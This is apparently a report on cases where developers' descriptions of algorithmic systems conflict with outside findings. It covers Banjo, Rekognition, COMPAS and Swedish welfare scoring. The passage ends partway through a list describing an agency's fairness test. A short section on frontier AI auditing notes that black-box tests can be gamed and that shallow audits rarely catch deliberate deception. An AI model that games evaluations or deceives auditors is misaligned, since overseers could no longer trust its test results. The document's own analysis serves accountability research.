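# When developers' descriptions of their AI systems conflict with independent technical findings

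## What counts as a discrepancy and how one is shown

Companies and public bodies that build or run algorithmic systems describe them in sales brochures, technical manuals, letters to watchdogs, benchmark charts and safety reports. In this report, a self-description is any such statement about what a system does, how it works, how well it performs or how safe it is. An independent finding is a result from someone who neither built nor runs the system, regardless of how much access they had to it. A discrepancy is a difference between a self-description and an independent finding about the same system, whether or not anyone meant to mislead.

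### Banjo

Banjo, a surveillance company in Park City, Utah, said its product, Live Time, would combine traffic cameras, 911 calls, social media and other feeds, and alert police to a shooting or a child abduction as it happened. In March 2020 Vice's *This Small Company Is Turning Utah Into a Surveillance Panopticon* reported the company's claim that its algorithms "detect anomalies" in the real world. By then the Utah attorney general's office had hired Banjo, under a contract that VentureBeat put at $20.7 million, and had encouraged local agencies to give it access to their systems. The state had paid more than $3.3 million since 2018, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *State auditors find that Banjo oversold its surveillance tech* (2021).

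In April 2020, news broke that Banjo's founder had once pleaded guilty to involvement in a shooting attack on a synagogue. The attorney general's office suspended the contract and asked the state auditor, John Dougall, to check the software for bias. Dougall convened a commission of advisers, which Banjo briefed that June, and the commission compared the briefing with Banjo's winning bid. The product Banjo presented looked like a dashboard of data from Utah's own agencies. Banjo mentioned an agreement to gather data from Twitter, but the commission saw no evidence of Twitter data in the product. The company also told the commission that it used no techniques that meet the industry definition of artificial intelligence. Dougall concluded in the Utah Office of the State Auditor's *Limited Review of Banjo* (2021) that Live Time "lacked the advertised AI technology".

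This is much weaker than inspecting the code and finding no AI in it. Dougall's list of procedures includes no code inspection, and Live Time no longer held any Utah data by the time of the review. The main evidence is Banjo's own statement, made after its founder had stepped down. VentureBeat's interpretation, that there was no algorithm to assess in the first place, goes further than the auditor did.

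The Utah Attorney General's Office (2021) replied that Banjo was still building and testing the system when the contract stopped, and that both sides had always expected more inputs to be added. That is a fair answer to the missing Twitter feed, but a poor one to Banjo's claim to the state that, in a mock abduction, police needed eight hours to find the child and Live Time needed eight minutes. The attorney general's office never checked this claim, and Dougall thought a skilled operator might have produced the result without any AI. He added that other vendors might well have matched what Live Time actually did, but the state had judged the bids on what vendors claimed.

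### Where developers describe their systems

Banjo's description of Live Time to a customer conflicted with the one it later gave a commission, so it matters whom a developer is addressing.

Advertising is the loosest kind of description. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), the US consumer protection agency, treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that affects the consumer's choice. It generally does not act against obvious puffery. A word like "revolutionary" is harder to refute than a testable claim like "98 percent accurate."

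Developers write technical documentation for a system's operators or for other engineers, and it is usually exact enough to check. It can also contradict the same company's advertising. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes a case involving Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used Rekognition at its default setting to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon answered that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But its promotional material had used 80% or 85%, the advice to set it higher was in manuals that users did not read, and at least one police client said it had not known about that advice.

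An official questioned by a watchdog or a parliament can answer exactly what was asked and still give a false impression, so the wording of both the question and the answer matters. Australian officials' account of the Robodebt scheme is an example.

A benchmark result is a score on a fixed set of tasks, and whoever publishes it has usually chosen the tasks, the settings and the comparison. In 2018 Microsoft said its machine translation system translated Chinese to English as accurately as human translators. Raji and colleagues report that outside researchers found the system no longer matched humans when they judged whole documents or compared it with expert translators.

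AI laboratories now also write risk reports, in which they use evidence to argue how likely their models are to cause catastrophic harm. Readers can't check a report by waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, so they have to judge whether its facts are correct and whether its conclusion follows from them.

### How a description fails

Some descriptions are false. ScaleFactor, a startup, told investors and customers that its AI could replace accountants for small businesses. Raji and colleagues cite former employees who said that dozens of accountants did most of the work by hand.

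Probably more often, a description is true of something other than the system being used. Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as "98 percent" accurate. In April 2025 the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC also alleged that the underlying model was effective only at classifying academic writing, though Workado claimed to have used blog posts and Wikipedia entries in developing it. The 98 percent figure may have been about right for academic writing, but the FTC did not say so, and the company settled.

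*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses "external validity" to mean whether a result carries over to other populations, tasks, organisations or versions of a system. A common way to check this is external validation, which means testing a model on data from people or places that its developer did not use to build it.

Versions and dates cause particular difficulty with AI laboratories. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that a laboratory runs many models at once, including internal ones with broader permissions than the public product, so an accurate finding about the flagship model can give a misleading picture of the company. Even an unchanged model behaves differently once its developer gives it a new tool or relaxes a filter. They think an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or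 weeks. Outsiders' tests also go out of date, so a test of last spring's version doesn't refute a claim about this autumn's.

A conclusion can also be right when the evidence for it is inadequate. Perhaps Live Time would have helped find an abducted child, but the mock kidnapping could not show this because nobody had separated the software's contribution from the operator's. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a designated assessor to examine whether the evidence supports the claimed use. If several explanations remain credible, the assessor should ask whether the same action would be justified under each. The FTC's final order against Workado follows a similar logic. The company may make a claim about a detector's effectiveness only if the claim is not misleading and the company already holds competent and reliable evidence for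 it, so a guess would violate the order even if it later turned out to be true.

Omissions can also count as discrepancies, but no description is complete, and the FTC accepts that not every omission deceives. Under its 1983 statement, an omission misleads when the seller withholds qualifying information that the audience needs to avoid drawing a false conclusion. Accurate small print does not necessarily correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. The Rekognition threshold looks like an example, since Amazon had written the advice down but not where a police buyer would see it. Outsiders find omissions hard to challenge because they must first know what is missing.

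None of these failures proves that anyone intended to deceive. Raji and colleagues describe a chain of people between the data and the customer (data managers, modellers, managers who translate for the business side, salespeople), and any of them can introduce an error into a claim. A salesperson may sincerely repeat an engineer's hope. An accurate figure may become outdated, a weak demonstration may convince the people who staged it, and a manual's author may wrongly assume that customers will read it. Showing intent requires evidence of what particular people knew when they made the statement, which a performance test does not provide. The FTC can act against a misleading claim without showing intent.

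Brundage and colleagues borrow the distinction between error and fraud from financial auditing. They propose four levels of audit for AI companies and expect the lower two to catch some errors but to be less likely to catch deliberate deception. An outsider who reports a discrepancy without alleging deception is therefore usually claiming as much as the evidence allows, and such a report doesn't rule deception out.

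### What "90% accurate" can mean

Several of the later disputes turn on a handful of measures, and one invented example is enough to define them. Take 10,000 people who receive a benefit, of whom 2% are committing fraud. That 2% is the base rate: how common the condition is in the group that the model scores. A model flags some of these people for investigation, with this result:

| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
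| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model correctly classifies 180 fraudsters and 8,820 honest people, or 9,000 out of 10,000, so its vendor can truthfully call it 90% accurate.

The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the system flags, here 980 out of 9,800, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 180 out of 1,160, or about 15.5%. So this 90% accurate model is wrong about more than five in every six people it flags. Honest people outnumber fraudsters 49 to 1, so a tenth of the honest people (980) is far more than nine tenths of the fraudsters (180).

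If fraud were ten times as common, the same model would catch 1,800 of 2,000 fraudsters and wrongly flag 800 of 8,000 honest people. Accuracy and the false positive rate would stay the same, but precision would rise to 69%. A vendor who tests on a sample with a high rate of fraud can therefore report its results correctly and still give a higher precision than customers will see.

Accuracy alone is nearly useless when the condition is rare. A program that flags nobody is 98% accurate in this population, making it more accurate than the model in the table.

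The remaining measure is the AUC (short for "area under the curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the model gives out only two scores, flag and no flag, and a tie counts as half a win, its AUC can be worked out from the table:

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.90$$

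The first term covers the pairs in which the model flags only the fraudster, and the second covers the ties. So "90%" could be this model's accuracy, its AUC, or the share of fraudsters it catches, and a brochure may not specify which.

Most real systems give each person a graded score, and the operator picks the cut-off for flagging. Suppose a strict cut-off catches half of the 200 fraudsters and flags 1% of the 9,800 honest people. That gives 100 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so the precision is just over one half. The score's AUC depends only on how it ranks people, so it stays the same at every cut-off and base rate. This makes AUC useful for comparing models, but nobody can work out from it alone how many honest people will be flagged.

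### What an outsider gets to see

Outsiders can often test a system only by giving it inputs and reading the outputs, which auditors call black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, object that there are far too many possible inputs to try, that testers cannot study a model apart from the filters around it, and that a developer who knows the test can fix the behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to the method. It treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because the outputs are direct evidence about the specific system and the same test still works after the developer changes the architecture.

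These positions are compatible. A few queries can disprove a claim that a system never does something, but queries are much worse at showing that such a claim is true. For example, Rekognition's false matches of members of Congress disproved any idea that it was safe at its default setting.

Outcome data are records of whom a system flagged and what later turned out to be true. Calculating precision or the false positive rate requires these records, since a flag alone is not evidence that the person committed fraud. If a public body runs the system, outsiders can try to get them through a freedom-of-information request, a legal demand for documents or data the body holds. The records may still be incomplete. If the agency investigates only the people it flags, the 20 fraudsters the model missed never appear in them.

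Access to the model or the code lets an outsider check how a system works as well as what it does. With a neural network this is white-box access, which covers the model's internal numbers and the ability to train it further. Casper and colleagues argue that it allows stronger attacks and can bring out harmful abilities that lie dormant in ordinary use. (Grey-box access is anything partway there.)

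With conventional software, showing a discrepancy can mean reading the source code. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* describes how, in 2020, a team at Northeastern University examined pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. Pymetrics claimed to test its models against the four-fifths rule, a US guideline on how far hiring rates may differ between groups, and to retrain any model that failed. The team checked whether the source code did what the documentation described and whether malicious inputs could get around the safeguard. Pymetrics paid for the work but did not know the tests in advance, and the team kept the right to publish.

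In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) reserve "external" for auditors who have no contract with the company they examine. These auditors typically struggle to get information and are open to corporate retaliation. Wilson's team had a contract with the company, so Birhane and colleagues would call its members internal auditors. The team's result is still an independent finding by the definition used here, because the team neither built nor ran the system.

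Internal documents and staff are the other source, and the most likely to show what a developer knew. Casper and colleagues call access to documents, training data and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. An auditor may have all of a model's weights without ever seeing its training data. Dougall's review of Banjo relied on internal material, a briefing and a bid document, and had no code or outcome data. As a result, much of the review depends on what the company chose to tell him.

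*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) treats time separately from access to the model and information about it. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, the lowest level of audit typically takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of the model and receive a limited amount of non-public information. The next level takes at least months, and auditors get partial access to the model's internals and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels, in which auditors would have white-box access and try to rule out deception, were not yet feasible. They found that, as of December 2025, most outside evaluators of the leading models had only the access of an ordinary user.

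## COMPAS: a recidivism score that did not match its documentation

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial program that American courts, jails and parole boards use to estimate how likely a person is to be arrested again. Northpointe, now called equivant, developed it in 1998. By 2018 agencies had used it on more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). The company keeps the weights in its formula secret, but outsiders could still study COMPAS by comparing its scores with arrest records, because a Florida sheriff's office released two years of scores under the state's open-records law.

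### What the company published

An agency's staff start with a 137-item questionnaire. Some items come from the person's criminal record, and others are questions such as how hard it is to find a job above the minimum wage. The software turns the answers into several scores, including the two discussed here, which rate the risk of any new offence and the risk of a violent one. For each, the software computes a raw score by formula and converts it to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing the person with a reference population. Typically, 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

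Northpointe's practitioner's guide gives the violent score as an equation, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, reproduce. With the weights numbered, it is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{violent score} = {} & -w_1(\text{age}) - w_2(\text{age at first arrest}) + w_3(\text{history of violence}) \\
& + w_4(\text{vocation and education}) + w_5(\text{history of noncompliance})
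\end{aligned}
$$

The guide shows every weight as *w* and gives no values. Because of the minus signs, a higher current age or age at first arrest lowers the score. The other three terms are subscales, each summarizing several questionnaire items. The guide lists these items but does not explain how they combine.

As Rudin and colleagues read the documentation, the general score has the same form, with the two ages plus subscales for criminal involvement, substance abuse, and vocational or educational problems. The Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016) instead lists the main factors as prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and juvenile delinquency. An outsider can't tell whether this list reflects another version of the tool or a misreading.

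Agencies use the scores at several stages. Broward County, Florida, used them mainly to decide whether to hold defendants before trial. In Wisconsin they appear in the reports that judges read before sentencing. A defendant named Loomis challenged this practice, but the state's Supreme Court upheld it in 2016, reasoning that the score was only advisory. The court required each report to warn that the company was withholding how it weighs the factors as a trade secret, as Rudin and colleagues recount in a later rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

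### ProPublica's test in Broward County

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) explains the method. ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the Broward County sheriff's office had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. It then looked them up by name and date of birth in the county's criminal records. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, but excluded traffic tickets, some minor local violations and arrests for missing a court date.

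For 7,214 people they had a full two years of records. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, because Northpointe's guide said that supervision agencies take more interest in both. The results for black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
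| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending lowered the false positive rates to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them.

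Larson and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a model that estimates how each of several factors changes the odds of an outcome, in this case a medium or high score. After adjusting for sex, age band, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was arrested again, they found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get such a score. ProPublica later relied on this figure when Northpointe accused it of ignoring the difference in rearrest rates.

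Northpointe published a 37-page critique, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. The company mainly argued that precision was about the same for both races, so a given score meant about the same thing for a black defendant as for a white one. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reached a similar conclusion from ProPublica's data. Among people scored low, police rearrested 29% of white and 35% of black defendants. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high ones. Lowenkamp worked for the federal courts' administrative office, which had built its own risk tool, but anyone can redo the calculation because ProPublica published its data.

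Flores and colleagues also objected that ProPublica had tested these scales on people awaiting trial, when Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or parole. That seems a fairer criticism of Broward County than of ProPublica, which tested the tool on the people the county was using it on. Several of Northpointe's other objections were minor. For example, ProPublica acknowledges in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that four of 10,985 records had overlapping time periods, too few to change any result.

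### Why both sides' numbers hold

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffenders | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 30 | 12 |
| Others flagged | 20 | 8 |
| Precision | 30 of 50 = 60% | 12 of 20 = 60% |
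| False positive rate | 20 of 50 = 40% | 8 of 80 = 10% |

In both groups, two of every five flags are wrong. But the score wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who would not have reoffended (40%), compared with 8 of 80 in group B (10%). If it flagged more people in group B until the false positive rate there also reached 40%, it would make 32 wrong flags. Even if it then caught all 20 reoffenders in group B, its precision for that group would drop from 60% to 38% (20 of 52).

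Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation. Write *p* for the base rate, PPV for precision, FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, meaning the share of reoffenders whom the score misses. Then:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If a score has the same precision for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly or never flags anyone correctly. Chouldechova concluded that the imbalance ProPublica found followed directly from equal precision in two groups with different rearrest rates.

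This is true of the gap's existence, but the equation doesn't fix its size. In Broward, the false positive rate for black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. With ProPublica's counts, the equation splits that ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes 1.63. COMPAS flagged 72% of black reoffenders and 52% of white ones, which contributes 1.38. Slightly higher precision for black defendants multiplies the ratio by 0.85. The theorem doesn't require the 1.38 factor, although a similar one usually appears when a group with a higher base rate faces the same cut-off.

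*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a related result for scores that are probabilities. It considered three conditions: a score of 70% means a 70% chance of reoffending in each group, the average score of people who reoffend is the same in each group, and the average score of people who don't is also the same in each group. No method can meet all three unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even coming close to all three requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal rates. The result also applies to a judge who estimates probabilities without software.

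Other measures of fairness give different results. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) compares the share of each group that COMPAS flagged with the share that reoffended. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS flagged 59% of black defendants and 35% of white defendants, while 51% of all black defendants and 39% of all white defendants were arrested again. By this measure, COMPAS was harsher on black defendants, even though its flags were about equally reliable for both groups.

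Northpointe and ProPublica agreed on the facts but disagreed about which figures show bias. ProPublica's own tables contain the precision figures that Northpointe relied on. The figures on both sides depend on arrests, and Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in rearrest rates reflects the criminal justice system as well as the defendants. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the error is in the outcome data, and comparing scores with those data won't reveal it.

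### Lay people and a two-variable model

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether COMPAS predicted better than much simpler methods. They recruited 400 people online and showed each one 50 short descriptions of Broward defendants, giving sex, age, current charge and number of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants guessed whether each defendant would reoffend within two years, and learned after each guess whether they were right. They averaged 62% accuracy, against 65% for COMPAS. When several people voted on each case, accuracy rose to 67%, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto.

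Dressel and Farid then fitted a model that used seven facts about each defendant. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that the model was 66.6% accurate, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS. A model that used only age and the number of previous convictions did about as well, and Dressel and Farid described it as nearly equivalent to COMPAS "with its 137 features."

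equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* called that number highly misleading. Most of the 137 items, the company replied, assess what help a person needs, and the risk assessment has "six inputs only." It was right that the risk scores do not use all 137 items. Rudin and colleagues later agreed that the violent score depends on at most 26 of them. (equivant did not list its six inputs, and the published equation for the violent score has five, three of which summarise many answers.) But the correction does not help COMPAS in the comparison, because two variables did as well as the company's formula however many inputs it has.

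The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested their two-variable model on the data they built it from, which can inflate accuracy. A model that small is unlikely to overfit thousands of records. But a model fitted to Broward data has an advantage there over a national product, so it was reasonable for equivant to ask for external validation.

It was less careful when it took the study as further confirmation that COMPAS meets an AUC standard of 0.70. Larson and colleagues had found a closely related measure of ranking accuracy to be 0.664 in Broward. They also reported that Northpointe's own validation study had found 0.68 and described values between 0.60 and 0.70 as low to moderate.

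*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) weakens the claim that untrained people match COMPAS, but not the claim that simple models do. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and got nearly the same result on the original task: 64% accuracy for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own simple model. They then used three other datasets, and the algorithms were more accurate than people on all of them. When the task was to predict violent offences, which only 11% of defendants committed, COMPAS was 89% accurate. People were 83% accurate if they learned the outcome after each guess, which judges seldom do, and 60% if they did not. Predicting that nobody would commit a violent offence would also have been 89% accurate.

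### Reconstructing the age term

Neither ProPublica nor Dressel and Farid had tested the published equation itself. Rudin and colleagues tested it with ProPublica's data, including the raw scores, and some additional county probation records. They lacked the answers for the vocational and substance-abuse subscales, so they could not recompute anyone's score and instead looked at the lowest score at each age.

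Suppose the equation is exact, and consider everyone aged 30. Only the two age terms can lower a score. Age at first arrest lowers it most for a person whose first arrest came at 30, and the subscales can only add to it. The lowest possible score at 30 therefore belongs to someone first arrested at 30 who has the minimum on every subscale. For such a person the two ages are equal, so with *c* as a constant:

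$$\text{lowest score at age } a = c - (w_1 + w_2)\,a$$

On a graph of score against age, the lowest points should therefore form a straight line, with everyone else's score above it. The missing survey answers then don't matter, as long as the data include at least one minimum-risk person at most ages. Measurement noise could not explain a departure from the line either, because a computer program calculates the scores.

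The lowest scores at each age formed a curve that flattened as age increased. For the general score, the minimum fell by about 0.056 per year of age up to 33, by 0.033 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The curve for the violent score bent more sharply. Its minimum fell by 0.205 per year before age 22 and by 0.026 per year after 48, so an extra year at age 20 lowered it about eight times as much as an extra year at 60. Rudin and colleagues excluded fewer than ten people per score because their recorded ages looked wrong.

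The argument depends on those minimum-risk people being in the data. Rudin and colleagues could check this fully for the criminal involvement subscale, partly for violence and noncompliance, and not at all for the other two. Of those two, the vocational subscale is the main concern because it feeds both scores. If hardly any 19-year-olds had the minimum on it, the lowest teenage scores would be above the line and the graph would bend the way they found. They thought minimum answers were common enough for the argument to hold, since each item has only a few possible values. The general score's curve also bends again at around 50, which is harder to explain by teenagers' job records.

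To treat the curve as the age term in the real formula, the researchers also had to assume that the formula adds its inputs together and that nothing except the age terms lowers a score. They said that only the designers of COMPAS have the true formula, "so our hypotheses cannot be verified."

Rudin and colleagues' other findings are less certain. After subtracting the age curve, they found little dependence on criminal history. They also listed people with long records and very low violent recidivism scores, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges who had the lowest score possible. They argued that, if the documentation was right, such a score could only result from incorrect or missing data. Northpointe answered that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges. Rudin and colleagues then reran the analysis of the general score with arrests, saw a somewhat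 clearer pattern, and conceded that cleaner data might reveal the dependence on criminal history.

### What the curve did to ProPublica's regression

ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. It therefore treated a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old as the same age, although the 44-year-old would get a much lower score on Rudin and colleagues' curve. Black defendants in Broward had a median age of 27 at assessment, compared with 33 for white defendants. If Black defendants were also younger within the bands, the regression would have attributed part of the effect of age to race.

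Rudin and colleagues reproduced ProPublica's large coefficient for race, then tried to predict what remained of the scores after subtracting their age curve. Adding race to the criminal-history variables barely improved the predictions. For the general score, their best model's typical error fell from 0.521 to 0.506 points. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

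This removes most of the support for the 45% figure but does not show that the true figure is zero. Every model tested improved slightly when race was included, and a small constant penalty for one group would hardly change the average error.

Rudin and colleagues argued that ProPublica's false positive rates were invalid too. They reasoned that because ProPublica had adjusted for age and criminal history, it must have thought that a score depending only on those would be fair. This argument concerns ProPublica's consistency, not the validity of the false positive rates, which are simple counts and require no assumption about age. They did show that age alone produces a sizeable gap. A rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under has a false positive rate about 10 percentage points higher for black defendants, roughly half the gap that ProPublica found for COMPAS.

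Secrecy had therefore misled a critic as well as the public. ProPublica had to guess how COMPAS used age and guessed wrong, and its conclusion about race circulated widely. Rudin and colleagues think other outside reconstructions made similar mistakes, including one by Stevenson and Slobogin that used only linear models. I don't think secrecy explains all of these errors, though.

Three flat bands would have been a poor fit even for the straight line in the published equation. Rudin and colleagues could find the mistake only because ProPublica, unlike Northpointe, had released its data and code.

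### An "informal description"

In a reply for Northpointe that Rudin and colleagues quote in part, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza objected that the critics had mistaken a "clearly informal description" in the practitioner's guide for a complete technical one. They wrote that transformations of variables were beyond the scope of a guide for practitioners.

Rudin and colleagues answered, "Is this truly an informal description? It is an equation!" They suggested that the correct version might contain *f*(age) and *g*(age at first arrest), where *f* and *g* are transformations known only to the company. They also took the reply as a sign that Northpointe had transformed age. Northpointe's reply is hard to read any other way, since a company whose formula was linear could have said so. The reply is better evidence against the published equation than the graph is, but it doesn't confirm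 the exact curve or the claims about race and criminal history.

Nothing here suggests that Northpointe meant to deceive anyone. A practitioner who relied on the guide would have known that youth raises the score, but not how steeply. That matters to a judge who regards youth as a reason for leniency and wants to know how much of a 19-year-old's high score comes from age.

Jackson and Mendoza also pointed out that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored does not. They cite Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who was denied parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but could not show that it had changed his score because he did not know how the score was calculated.

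In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on the reconstruction, Chouldechova agreed that transparency is fundamentally important but pointed out that scores only inform decisions. A simple public formula doesn't show what a judge will do with the score.

### Validation since 2020

Rudin and colleagues say that by the time of the 2020 exchange, Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) still describes the weights as proprietary, but cites Rudin and colleagues' 2020 paper for this.

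Severson's draft report covers a New Mexico jail that uses COMPAS to decide how securely to house people. Jackson and Mendoza carried out the jail's previous validation, in 2020. Severson examined whether people broke the jail's rules in 40,170 bookings from April 2021 to December 2024, leaving out cases in which staff had overridden the program's recommendation. People broke the rules in 14.4% of bookings. Severson is outside the company and used newer data from a different state, but the study tests predictions of misconduct in custody, so it cannot settle how well COMPAS predicts rearrest or how the recidivism scores use age.

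## Benefit-fraud scoring in Sweden and Britain

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have both built and used their own machine-learning models to choose which benefit claimants their staff should check. Both have withheld most of the technical details, saying fraudsters could use them, so outsiders had less information than ProPublica had in Florida. In Sweden, a supervisory body eventually gave journalists the data that the agency had refused them. In Britain, campaigners obtained the department's own analysis without some of the most useful parts.

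### How journalists got the Swedish data

Swedish parents who stay home with a sick child can claim temporary parental benefit. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model* reports that the Social Insurance Agency introduced its scoring system in 2013 and a high enough score automatically started an investigation. The agency referred the people with the highest scores to investigators who look for deliberate fraud.

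In 2018 the agency's independent supervisor, the ISF, concluded that the model "in its current design does not pass for equal treatment." The ISF had compared each group's share of the mistakes the model found with its share of the mistakes in a random sample. The agency rejected the conclusion and said it was unclear whether such tests were "accepted ways of testing equal treatment," according to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine*. The objection had some merit, because a model can pass one measure of fairness and fail another, as COMPAS did. But the agency then refused to release anything that would have let others test the model with a different measure.

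Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, sent its first freedom-of-information request in October 2021. The agency rejected that request and nearly all of the dozens that followed over three years. It once told the reporters that information already printed in its annual reports was confidential. The reporters then asked the ISF for the dataset behind its 2018 report, and the ISF released it, although the agency had refused them the same data.

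The dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 and records whether each had made a mistake in their application. The model picked 5,082 of them, and the agency picked the other 1,047 at random. Lighthouse Reports (2024), a summary of the newsroom's investigation, describes all 6,129 people as flagged by the algorithm, which is wrong according to the newsroom's own methodology. The records don't show whether a mistake was deliberate.

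### What the random cases made possible

The 5,082 flagged cases are enough to calculate the model's precision. Testing whether it flags too many women also requires knowing how many women applied, and calculating its false positive rate requires knowing how many applicants made no mistake.

The random cases supply estimates of both. Men made up 43.94% of them, so Lighthouse Reports and its partner, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, estimated that men were 43.94% of the year's 977,730 applicants, or about 429,600 people. The share of random cases with a mistake gives the mistake rate for each group. For any group:

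$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{people wrongly flagged}}{\text{applicants}\times(1-\text{mistake rate})}$$

This assumes that the model scored everyone who applied. The results, as ratios between groups, were:

| Groups compared | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | about 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
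| No university degree to degree | over 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | about 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

Among applicants who had made no mistake, those without a degree were more than three times as likely to be investigated as graduates. The absolute risk was low for everyone, since the model selected only about one applicant in 190.

The precision column partly supports the agency's position. The model's flags were correct more often for people of foreign background than for people of Swedish background, and they were also correct more often for people without degrees and people on low incomes than for their counterparts. If the agency only wanted to find as many mistakes as possible per investigation, these averages would give it no reason to investigate fewer people in those groups. Lighthouse Reports also found that all four disadvantaged groups made up a larger share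 of the people flagged than of the people who made mistakes in the random sample. But when a model selects only the riskiest half percent, a modest difference in mistake rates can produce a large difference in who gets selected, even if the model's scores are accurate.

In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women over 1.5 times as often and was slightly less reliable when it did. The COMPAS trade-off can't explain this gap because it arises only when groups have different base rates. If women and men make mistakes equally often, a woman who had made one was about 1.4 times as likely to be caught as a man who had (1.5 divided by 1.08).

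The random sample contained only about 460 men and 590 women, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in their mistake rates. The false positive comparison would still hold, because if 25% of women made mistakes instead of 20%, their false positive rate would rise by only about 7%.

Lighthouse Reports tested the statistical significance of the differences by resampling the data 10,000 times. Eight outside experts reviewed parts of the work, including Alexandra Chouldechova, whose equation had explained much of the COMPAS dispute. The data were seven years old when the investigation came out; the reporters had asked for newer data but didn't get it. They could examine only one characteristic at a time, so they couldn't tell how the model treated, say, women of foreign background. Because the agency disclosed neither the code nor the input variables, nobody outside it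 can say why the model favoured men.

### The agency's own fairness test

After the ISF's report, the agency designed an equal-treatment procedure with up to three steps. Lighthouse Reports learned about the procedure from a document it obtained under freedom-of-information law.

1. For each group, compare its share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has at least doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the testing stops there.
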